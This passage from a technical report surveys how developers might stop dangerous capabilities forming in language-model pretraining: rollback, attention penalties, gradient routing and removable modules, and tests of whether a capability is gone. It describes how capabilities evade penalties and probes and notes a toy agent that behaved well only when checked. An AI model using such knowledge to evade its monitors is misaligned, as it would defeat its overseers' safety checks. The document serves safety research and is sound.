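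The proof also assumes that gradients stay within a fixed limit and that every step uses the entire dataset. Language models train on small batches with an adaptive optimiser, so the guarantee does not cover them. Mu and Klabjan's own experiments used large batches instead of the full dataset to save computation. They tested two small classifiers, one predicting the length of hospital stays and the other labelling celebrity photographs as male or female, and deleted the data of a few people, 1% to 2% of the total.

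To measure what remained, they tried to distinguish the deleted people's data from data on people the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the photographs, an attack that compared the model before and after deletion scored 0.77 after a rewind of a tenth of training or less, and 0.68 after a rewind of just over a third. It scored 0.85 when they simply continued training on the remaining data. But the attack scored 0.81 after complete retraining without noise, so the noise must account for at least part of the lower scores. The noise also reduced the classifier's score on ordinary test photographs from 0.98 to about 0.95.

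For a dangerous capability, the larger limitation is that rewinding guarantees only that the influence of specific examples is removed. If a model can still learn induction from the remaining text, one trained from scratch on that text will form induction heads, and so will a perfectly rewound model. Rewinding is better suited to removing knowledge that comes from a small, identifiable set of documents.

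### Choosing how far to go back

Returning to the latest checkpoint before the event suits a loss spike, but it would probably keep the precursor of an unwanted capability, because an alarm goes off only after the precursor has begun to form.

Some instabilities develop long before they show in the loss. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that, in models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, skipping the triggering batch and reverting the optimiser's state only postponed further spikes. They also studied a slower failure in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. The model's output scores grow very large well before the loss rises, and rounding errors grow with them. Returning to a checkpoint just before the rise would therefore restore a model in which the problem was already well advanced.

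To find a better restart point, the developer can measure the precursor on saved checkpoints, working backwards from the alarm until the score is no higher than in blocked runs. Suppose the alarm goes off at 4.5 trillion tokens, the developer has a checkpoint every 250 billion, and the score first rises above that level at 3.75 trillion. The latest candidate is then the checkpoint at 3.5 trillion. As a second test, the developer can briefly fine-tune this checkpoint and much earlier ones on the capability. The candidate passes if it learns the capability no faster than the earlier checkpoints do.

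A single low score is weak evidence that a checkpoint lacks a capability. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. A developer looking for the last checkpoint without a capability could mistake such a dip for the capability's absence, so the neighbouring checkpoints need testing too. The chosen score may also fail to detect some of the early changes that prepare for a capability, as attention scores failed to detect the earliest trace of induction in Hoogland and colleagues' model.

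How much a deeper rollback helps depends on what follows it. Suppose again that a capability emerges after a fixed amount of influence from the training data has accumulated, and that the alarm comes 84% of the way there. In a run of 20 trillion tokens with an alarm at 4.5 trillion, emergence would come at about 5.4 trillion. To postpone it beyond the end of the run, the developer would have to remove the following share of the influence in the data still to come:

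| Resume from | Training discarded | Influence to remove from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens (no rollback) | none | 94% |
| 3.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 89% |
| 2 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 81% |
| The beginning | 4.5 trillion | 73% |

The gain is also modest for a body of knowledge. The simple estimate for late filters gives a slowdown of about 4.4 for a filter that starts at 4.5 trillion tokens, and 5.7 if training is first rolled back to 3.5 trillion. On these assumptions, a rollback makes the next intervention somewhat easier, but most of the slowdown must still come from that intervention.

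### What a rollback costs: an illustrative calculation

In the same run, returning from 4.5 to 3.5 trillion tokens discards 1 trillion tokens, or 5% of the run, before any repeated attempts or idle hardware. That is about seven times as many tokens as the deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model. If the alarm comes at $A$ tokens, the restart point is $R$, the whole run is $N$ tokens and the developer rolls back $k$ times, the extra training as a share of the run is

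$$\frac{k(A-R)}{N}.$$

This assumes that each failed attempt continues until it reaches $A$ again. Later detection raises the cost quickly when the restart point stays the same:

| Alarm at | Discarded by one return to 3.5 trillion | Share of the run | Share after three rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 5% | 15% |
| 6 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 trillion | 6.5 trillion | 32.5% | 97.5% |
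| 18 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 72.5% | 217.5% |

Waiting can waste more training time than the rollback itself. If the 20-trillion-token run takes 100 days, it processes 0.2 trillion tokens a day. Leaving the machines idle for a week to build a new filter loses 1.4 trillion tokens of training. The developer could let the original run continue during that week, but would have to discard that extra training too if the rollback went ahead.

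Hardware failures add to the delay. According to *opt 175b*, a page of notes on Meta's 175-billion-parameter run, training ran only 52% to 59% of the time. At that rate, repeating ten days of computation would take 17 to 19 days.

Each failed attempt uses as much compute as the first, so it makes sense to test the changed data on a smaller model before rolling back the large one, as Hugging Face did with its bug fix. The test is informative only if the smaller model would acquire the capability without the change, since otherwise the capability would be absent whether or not the change worked.

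## Penalising a structure, or confining it to weights that can be removed

A developer who resumes training from an earlier checkpoint can keep the same data and change how the model learns from it. One option is targeted regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss to penalise a particular internal structure. Another is to let the model learn the capability but confine it to a small set of weights that the developer can later delete. Researchers have tested penalties on attention patterns in models of up to about 110 million parameters. They have tested confinement mostly on knowledge of particular subjects, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

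### A penalty on syntactic attention

The best-studied penalty comes from the BERT experiments of Chen and colleagues, who had found that attention between grammatically related words forms shortly before the model does well on a grammar benchmark. To test whether the grammar depends on the attention, they trained BERT with the loss

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j),$$

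$$\gamma(x_i,x_j)=\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}+\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}.$$

The first term, $L_{\text{MLM}}$, is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in masked words. $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, so the double sum covers every such pair in the text. $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\gamma$ adds the strongest attention in one direction to the strongest in the other. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it.

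To suppress the attention, they set $\lambda$ to 0.001. A passage of 400 words contains nearly 400 related pairs, each of which can contribute as much as 2 to the sum, so even this small $\lambda$ can add about 0.8 to an ordinary loss of about 1.8.

Because the formula takes the maximum over all heads, the developer doesn't have to know which heads will specialise. If one head weakens and another replaces it, the penalty applies to the replacement. The method does require knowing which pairs of words are related throughout the training text, which Chen and colleagues determined by running an automatic parser over Wikipedia. Taking the maximum also leaves a loophole, since four heads that each give a related word 25% of their attention incur no more penalty than one head that does so.

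They trained three models with each setting:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

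Permanent suppression weakened the models' grammar. Guessing would score 0.5 on this benchmark, and at 100,000 steps the suppressed models had about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. At 300,000 steps they had about half, but results varied enough between runs that the further decline could be chance. On GLUE, a set of language tasks that models attempt after fine-tuning, the suppressed models scored 0.69 at 100,000 steps, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary ones. At 300,000 steps the scores were 0.73 and 0.74.

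Suppression for only 3,000 steps did no harm. The loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Rewarding the attention throughout training raised the loss more than penalising it did, so more of the structure is not necessarily better, even though it is useful.

### The strategy that formed instead

In the permanently suppressed models, the loss began to drop sharply around step 6,000, long before the steep drop in ordinary runs between steps 20,000 and 30,000. For a while these models did better than the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the penalty had allowed another strategy to develop sooner, one that normally develops more slowly because it competes with syntactic attention.

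The rival strategy seems to use the meaning of words across a long passage instead of the grammatical relations between nearby ones. When the suppressed models filled in a missing word using passages of different lengths, their performance improved first on the longest passages and only later on shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close two words were, but this is weaker evidence because attention weights are an imperfect guide to the information a model uses.

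A penalty blocks one way of reducing the loss, but training still favours any other way. The alternative that BERT learned was worse at grammar, so its benchmark score fell. If a different structure were penalised, the model might learn a substitute that supports the unwanted capability just as well, and a developer who measured only the penalised structure would miss it.

Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at various points and compared the models at step 100,000. After a brief suppression, syntactic attention formed sooner than usual and rose more sharply. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise. Once the rival strategy had become established, the sharp rise did not happen even after the penalty was lifted. In this case, a penalty lasting a small part of the run changed what the model could learn later.

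The worst models came from lifting the penalty while the rival strategy was still forming. They had a higher loss and lower scores on grammar and GLUE than models whose penalty was lifted earlier or later. The pattern held when every model trained for exactly 50,000 steps after the penalty was lifted, so a shortage of training time does not explain it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is unusually fragile during such a transition, and that a few badly directed updates can do lasting damage. This may be because a half-changed model has gone too far towards the rival strategy to develop syntactic attention properly, but is no longer under pressure to finish developing that strategy.

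This is awkward for a developer acting on an alarm, because a good alarm goes off when a transition is approaching or has begun, and changing the loss then could damage the whole model. However, the experiments applied every penalty from the first step and varied only when it ended, so they do not show what happens when a developer introduces a penalty partway through a run.

### A penalty on copying

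Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) extended the method to induction heads in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They wanted to explain why language models predict human reading times best early in training and less well afterwards. The decline starts at about the time specialised attention heads form, so they trained two-layer versions of GPT-2, with eight heads per layer, using a penalty to suppress the specialised heads.

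For induction they used

$$L_{\text{COPY}}(x)=L_{\text{CLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in PM(x_i)}\alpha(x_i,x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{CLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and $PM(x_i)$ contains the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. These are exactly the positions to which an induction head attends.

The penalty is difficult to apply to ordinary text because induction heads also respond to approximate repetitions, and nobody knows how similar two passages must be to count as a repetition. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore calculated it on artificial sequences, each made by repeating a random block of 50 to 512 tokens. Alternating between steps on ordinary text and steps on these sequences made training unstable, so they trained the model on ordinary text and added a small penalty at every step.

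In the ordinary model, the highest prefix-matching score rose abruptly at about 64 million tokens. In the penalised models, it stayed close to zero for all 10 billion tokens of training, whether $\lambda$ was 0.001 or 0.01. The penalised models also benefited less from earlier context when predicting ordinary text. The second result matters more because the prefix-matching test uses repeated random tokens, much like the sequences on which the model was penalised. A model could avoid the penalty and score low on the test by learning not to copy random tokens.

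A deeper model might also avoid the penalty and still copy. After the sequence A, B, C, a previous-token head can record at C's position that the preceding token was B. A later head could then obtain B by attending to C, which the penalty does not cover. Two-layer models have few such alternatives, so their results may overstate how well the penalty would work in a large model.

The syntactic penalty also worked. At the lower strength, syntactic attention appeared briefly and then faded almost to nothing, while at the higher strength it barely formed. Grammar scores fell further under the stronger penalty.

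Aoyama and Wilcox compared suppression during training with removing heads afterwards. They switched off one head at a time in GPT-2 models with one or two layers and in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, then measured how well each model's predictions matched human reading times. If induction heads or syntactic heads caused the poorer match, removing them should have improved it more than removing other heads. In one Pythia model, removing heads with higher prefix-matching scores tended to give larger improvements (a correlation of 0.7), but across 200 such comparisons no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

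Suppressing syntactic attention during training generally improved the match at the end of the run, while suppressing copying had mixed effects. The heads may matter mainly because of what the model learns after they form, which removing them later cannot undo. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty acted on all heads together, while the later test removed only one. Even so, developers should not assume that deleting a circuit from a finished model will have the same effect as preventing it from forming.

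### Controlling which weights learn

Confinement requires no description of the circuit. The developer labels some of the training text and decides which weights may learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to find how each part affected the loss. For a training example $z$ and a component $v$, they computed

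$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}.$$

The sum runs over the components $u$ that use $v$'s output. If every multiplier $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A multiplier of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection, and the developer can choose different multipliers for different examples. The model's predictions still use the whole network.

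To remove a model's knowledge of a subject, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some layers of a new model. During training, they directed updates from text on that subject mainly to those neurons by reducing or reversing the learning rate elsewhere in the same layers. They then deleted the extra neurons and trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

In their first language experiment, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated the fifth that were about forests and trees as unwanted. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering them out gave the removal that was hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, and increasingly so as they routed more text.

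They then tried a very simple labelling rule on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69 nats, but raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. The selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two of the biology papers. The loss was then 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on web text.

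The remaining biology loss was nearly as large, at 0.17 nats, when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the method had affected more than the words on the list. In another model, with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but related tokens such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that dimension.

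### How unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this spread absorption. In their explanation, training on the labelled examples creates useful features in the reserved weights. When the model later reads related text without a label, those features are active and help to predict it. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training pushes it less strongly to learn the same features. The updates from the unlabelled text also tend to strengthen the features already in use.

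The explanation requires the reserved weights to take part in predictions on unlabelled text. Consistent with this, absorption did not occur in a rival design that used one set of neurons for the unwanted stories and another for everything else. In that design, an unlabelled forest story was processed only by the neurons for ordinary stories, which learned it as if no neurons had been reserved.

The main advantage of confinement over filtering is absorption. If a classifier misses a hazardous document, the document updates all of a filtered model's weights. With confinement, the model may still store much of the same knowledge in the weights that the developer will delete.

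Cloud and colleagues also applied the idea to a behavioural tendency, though they used reinforcement learning instead of pretraining and a world of only five by five squares. A program was meant to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could check only some outcomes, and the program could tell in advance which squares they could check. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost under supervision and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. The researchers largely avoided this problem by routing the checked outcomes to separate parts of the network, then using only the part for diamonds. With 5% of outcomes open to checking, this method did about as well as others did with 30%. The result depends on the remaining part being able to act sensibly alone, which may not be true of a language model.

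### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* tests an improved version, selective gradient masking. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | While the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
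| Unlabelled or uncertain | All weights active | All weights |

The training in the second row prepares the model for the removal of the reserved weights, because the model learns to predict ordinary text without them. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

Selective gradient masking improves on the earlier version by blocking the learning signal at a different point. The earlier version blocked it partway through backpropagation, which also distorted the updates to everything earlier in the network. It still let the unwanted text change the ordinary weights that carry a layer's result back to the residual stream. Selective gradient masking calculates all the updates normally, then cancels those for the ordinary weights.

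To measure how much knowledge escaped into the ordinary weights, the researchers trained models of 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some Spanish text unlabelled, removed the reserved weights after training, and asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in order to predict Spanish equally well. In one case the model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up like an ordinary model that had read 965,000, so the leakage was

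$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx0.007.$$

The leakage is 1 by definition for a filter that misses the same text. By comparison, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. But Spanish is easy to separate from English because it has so many words of its own.

The researchers also looked for absorption directly, by measuring which weights unlabelled text would change. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. The ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, slightly larger from English. The low leakage is therefore hard to explain unless the updates from Spanish pointed in directions that produced little learning in the ordinary weights. The researchers did not measure direction, so the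 result supports absorption but does not fully explain it.

A harder test trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with an automatic classifier labelling the biology articles. The weights reserved for biology were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After these were removed, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter dropped only biology articles or also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the stricter filter, but needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach a given loss on general text.

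Fine-tuning restored the masked model's performance on biology slowly. The model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to match an unfiltered model, the same as a model trained with the strict filter. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. Biology made up 3.7% of the original training text, or about 137 million tokens. Recovery after masking therefore took roughly two-thirds of that amount, and recovery after RMU took about a tenth. All these comparisons use loss because the models were too small for a meaningful exam on hazardous knowledge.

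### A removable module for each subject

The largest experiments come from AE Studio, a technology company that worked with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a transformer, next to the layer's main block of neurons. If $E_1$ is the main block and the others are modules, the layer's output is

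$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_iE_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The main block is always on, so $m_1=1$. Each other $m_i$ is 1 if the developer includes that subject's module and 0 if they remove it. One trained model can therefore serve a virology laboratory with the virology module on and everyone else with it off.

During training, text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Roland and colleagues varied this proportion in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They scored performance as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. When sensitive text never updated the shared weights, the model without its modules scored 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on the rest. When sensitive text always updated them, it scored 0.89 and 0.97. Updating the shared weights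 more often improved the model overall but left more of its ability on the removed topics in place.

Training on general text updates the shared weights, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on. When the modules were always off during this training, switching one on afterwards lowered the model's score on general text from 0.98 to 0.87. When a module was always on, the model came to depend on having one, and its score with none on fell to 0.79.

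They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a module removed, the model predicted text on that module's subject about as badly as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. Fine-tuning on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, recovered little more of the knowledge than it did in the filtered model. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible, did not withstand the same fine-tuning. This is a weak attack, though, and Roland and colleagues expect fine-tuning on more data to recover part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

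Removal worked surprisingly well here, given that half the training batches on sensitive subjects also updated the shared weights, which could have learned some of the knowledge. With text that was actually dangerous, a developer might prefer to block those updates completely and accept a somewhat worse model.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those of filtering. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run. In a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues say that this trend is relative, and that larger models still perform better on the removed subjects than smaller ones.

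Confinement again worked better than filtering when labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels at random and kept all the modules on for unlabelled text. After removal, the model did as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. On general text, the figures were 96% for the modules and 99% for filtering. The score on the removed subjects was still as high as 60% partly because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which any model of this kind learns from other papers.

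Real classifiers miss the documents that look least like the labelled examples, rather than a random selection, and a module may absorb those documents least well. In the shorter account, Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, along with how to train a modular model to follow instructions. When they published this work in July 2026, Anthropic had not used the method in its production models.

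### Which one a developer could still use after an alarm

A penalty changes only the loss, so a developer can introduce it at any checkpoint. But it has to act on a quantity that can be measured at every training step and is differentiable with respect to the weights. Attention scores meet these conditions, but the result of a test that involves fine-tuning the model does not, and neither does a general sign that something is changing. The developer also needs text on which to measure the structure. A parser provided this text for syntactic attention, and a random number generator provided it for copying, but no comparable source exists for deception or long-range planning.

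Dearnaley's warning about editing a model based on an alarm's readings also applies to penalties. A prefix-matching score near zero is ordinarily strong evidence that the structure is absent, but it is weak evidence if the run penalised high scores, so the developer needs a second measurement that the penalty has not affected.

Confinement doesn't require a known circuit, and it leaves a working version of the capability for trusted users. It suits subjects better than circuits such as the one for copying, because copying is useful across so much of the corpus that routing all the relevant text to a small set of weights would probably damage the rest of the model. Like filtered models, models trained with confinement can probably still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, according to *Beyond Data Filtering*.

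The main obstacle after an alarm is that the knowledge is already in the shared weights. A developer could add new modules to a partly trained model and route later text on the subject to them, but deleting the modules would remove only what the model learned after they were added. A filter introduced late has the same limit. None of these experiments tested adding modules partway through training.

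A related method lets the developer decide later whether to add a subject, provided that it was left out from the start. The developer trains the main model on filtered data, then freezes it and trains a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, on the withheld text. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, adapters did about as well as modules when all the labels were correct, although performance fell when several adapters were active at once. With half the labels missing, the adapters did no better than filtering, because the unlabelled text had already gone into the main model.

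## Testing whether the capability is gone

A penalty, a filter or a rollback can silence the alarm and still leave the capability in place. A developer needs four tests to find out, because each can miss something:

| Test | What a good result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original internal score | The structure behind the alarm is absent | Another mechanism that does the same job |
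| Behaviour under strong elicitation | The capability is hard to draw out | Abilities that the chosen methods or question formats don't reach |
| Relearning, compared with a model never trained on the material | The weights hold little that would speed up relearning | Damage that stops the model learning anything |
| Wanted skills | The intervention was selective | Damage to skills that nobody tested |

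The evidence on these tests comes from models with up to 9 billion parameters. Much of it concerns attempts to remove knowledge from finished models, not interventions during pretraining.

### Why a silent score is weak evidence

An internal score measures one structure, and the capability may depend on that structure less than the developer thinks. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads underlie much of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained a 1-billion-parameter model in a way that discouraged copying. Only one of its heads ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, a defining behavior of induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A developer trying to prevent the model from learning tasks from examples would have taken the low scores for success, but the model acquired that ability at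 about the same point in training as the ordinary one. When the examples did not contain the answer, it got 22.1% of questions right across 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

A high induction score can also mislead. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short strings of repeated random tokens to the pretraining data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction scores rose, but the models did not become consistently better at learning from examples. Removing the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each layer harmed models trained only on natural text the most. In the other models, the computation was apparently spread across several heads, so each mattered less.

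### A circuit that became less necessary

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much OLMo-2-1B depended on one circuit at ten checkpoints. The circuit was for indirect object identification, the task that Dahiya and Blondin also studied. For example, the model must complete "Anna and Tom met at the station before Anna gave the ticket to" with "Tom".

For each of 500 sentences, they ranked the model's attention heads and blocks of neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 30%. The circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least 95% of the sentences. They then set its output to zero and calculated

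$$\text{necessity}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{circuit}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}.$$

$A_{\text{intact}}$ is the accuracy of the whole model, $A_{\text{circuit}}$ is its accuracy with the circuit removed, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is its accuracy with randomly chosen components from outside the circuit removed instead, matched to the circuit in number and kind. If the three were 90%, 27% and 81%, necessity would be 60%.

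Necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage of pretraining, at about 4 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the model on about 51 billion tokens of selected data while lowering the learning rate. In the two checkpoints taken after this phase, necessity was 9% and 13%.

Nobody had tried to suppress the circuit, but an intervention just before the final phase would have looked successful if a developer had measured the circuit's necessity just after that phase. A developer can avoid this error by comparing the treated model with an untreated one at the same point in training.

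Low necessity also doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability. Li and Subramani looked for circuits of individual neurons in five other models, which had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. These models did the task with the two names almost perfectly, and removing the neurons most often involved did not change their accuracy.

The fall in necessity in OLMo-2-1B has at least two possible explanations. Different sentences may have come to rely on different components. When the ranking kept only the top 10%, the components common to nearly all sentences made up 19% to 26% of each sentence's list for most of the main stage, but 7% after the final phase. Removing random components may also have become more harmful, which lowers necessity even if the circuit matters as much as before. The model has only 272 components, and on a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, removing random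 ones after the final phase cut accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%. Removing the circuit cut it to 28–30%.

### Circuits that many tasks share

Li and Subramani also asked whether removing a circuit harms only the task it came from. In the five other models, they compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed that task's own circuit with how much it fell, on average, when they removed the circuits of five other tasks. They call the difference the specificity gap. For circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, it was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they ranked the components. For example, removing the addition circuit hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit did.

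The circuits for the six tasks overlapped heavily. In one 3-billion-parameter model, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons that probably do general work such as storing knowledge. Deleting such a circuit would damage much of the model along with the target capability.

Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example. A developer who removed only the shared neurons would do less damage elsewhere but might leave the capability working on many inputs.

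### How other mechanisms take over

When researchers switch off one attention head, others often partly compensate without any retraining. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this in many of the later layers of Pythia 1B and other models.

The components that compensate for removed ones can be hard to identify beforehand. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has three main heads that supply the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and eight known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 at picking out the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

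Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on in an emergency. They are counterweights that already push against the main signal, and they push less as it weakens. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false, the researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A component's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

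$$E(\lambda)=a+b\lambda.$$

With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=-3$, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the main signal is gone. It appears to suppress the capability until the developer removes the circuit it was counteracting. Of the 81 components tested, 52 were counterweights, though that proportion depends on how the researchers chose the components. After an intervention, a developer therefore has to rank all the components again in the treated model.

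Further training gives a model time to build a replacement, as BERT did when it was penalised for syntactic attention. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed the half of a 66-million-parameter model's neurons most closely associated with place names. The model's score for recognising names in text fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers now represented places. But the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so the model may have recovered quickly because the task is easy to learn rather than because the knowledge had survived.

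### Keeping some measurements out of training

Training a model directly against a detector can make the detector unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this for detectors that stayed fixed during training. The practical rule is to divide the measurements into two groups before intervening. The developer can use one group to raise alarms, set penalties and adjust the data, and save the other for the final test, with its pass marks already fixed.

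Choosing between runs uses up a measurement as well. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of the models that still have the capability. A developer who restarts training until a model passes, and whose interventions never work, has a

$$1-0.9^{7}\approx 52\%$$

chance of a false success within seven attempts. A second test that played no part in the choice would catch most of these, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes.

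The withheld tests should therefore be of a different kind from the alarm. If the alarm for copying measures attention on repeated random tokens, the withheld tests could measure how accurately the model completes repeated passages of ordinary prose, or names that reappear with different spacing or capital letters. If the alarm is a linear probe, the developer can fit a new probe to the treated model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), which studied a model with 1 billion parameters, found that withheld probes added little when probes could be retrained.

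### Drawing out the capability without teaching it

Strong elicitation can expose knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that scored 29.9% on questions about hazardous biology after RMU unlearning. Fine-tuning it on five samples from outside the hazardous material raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. The model could hardly have learned the subject from those samples, so it had probably retained the knowledge after unlearning.

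Other methods can also give the model the answers, even when they don't change its weights. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model until it had memorised the biology test, then used the copy to optimise a string of tokens to place before each question. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, which is more than the roughly 1,430 bits needed to encode the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions.

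The question format also affects the score. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took its most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test gives the model, and testing in several formats. Like brief fine-tuning, each method also needs a comparison with a model that never saw the material.

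### Designing a relearning test

A model can retain a capability in its weights even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

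Here is a design for a similar test after an intervention during pretraining. **All the numbers are invented.**

1. **Set the pass mark.** A model trained without any intervention scores 60% on a four-option test of the subject, and guessing would score 25%. Recovery means regaining 90% of that advantage, which is a score of 56.5%.
2. **Record the original exposure.** The untreated model first reached the pass mark after reading 1 billion tokens about the subject.
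3. **Train a comparison model.** It has the same size and training data as the treated model, but without any text on the subject.
4. **Fine-tune both models on the same text about the subject.** Try several learning rates, as Lee and colleagues did, and use each model's fastest recovery.
5. **Teach both models a harmless subject that is new to them.** This checks whether the treated model can still learn at a normal speed.

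The results might look like this, with percentages of the original 1 billion tokens in brackets:

| Treated model recovers after | Comparison model gets there after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens (1%) | 800 million (80%) | The treated model kept most of the capability |
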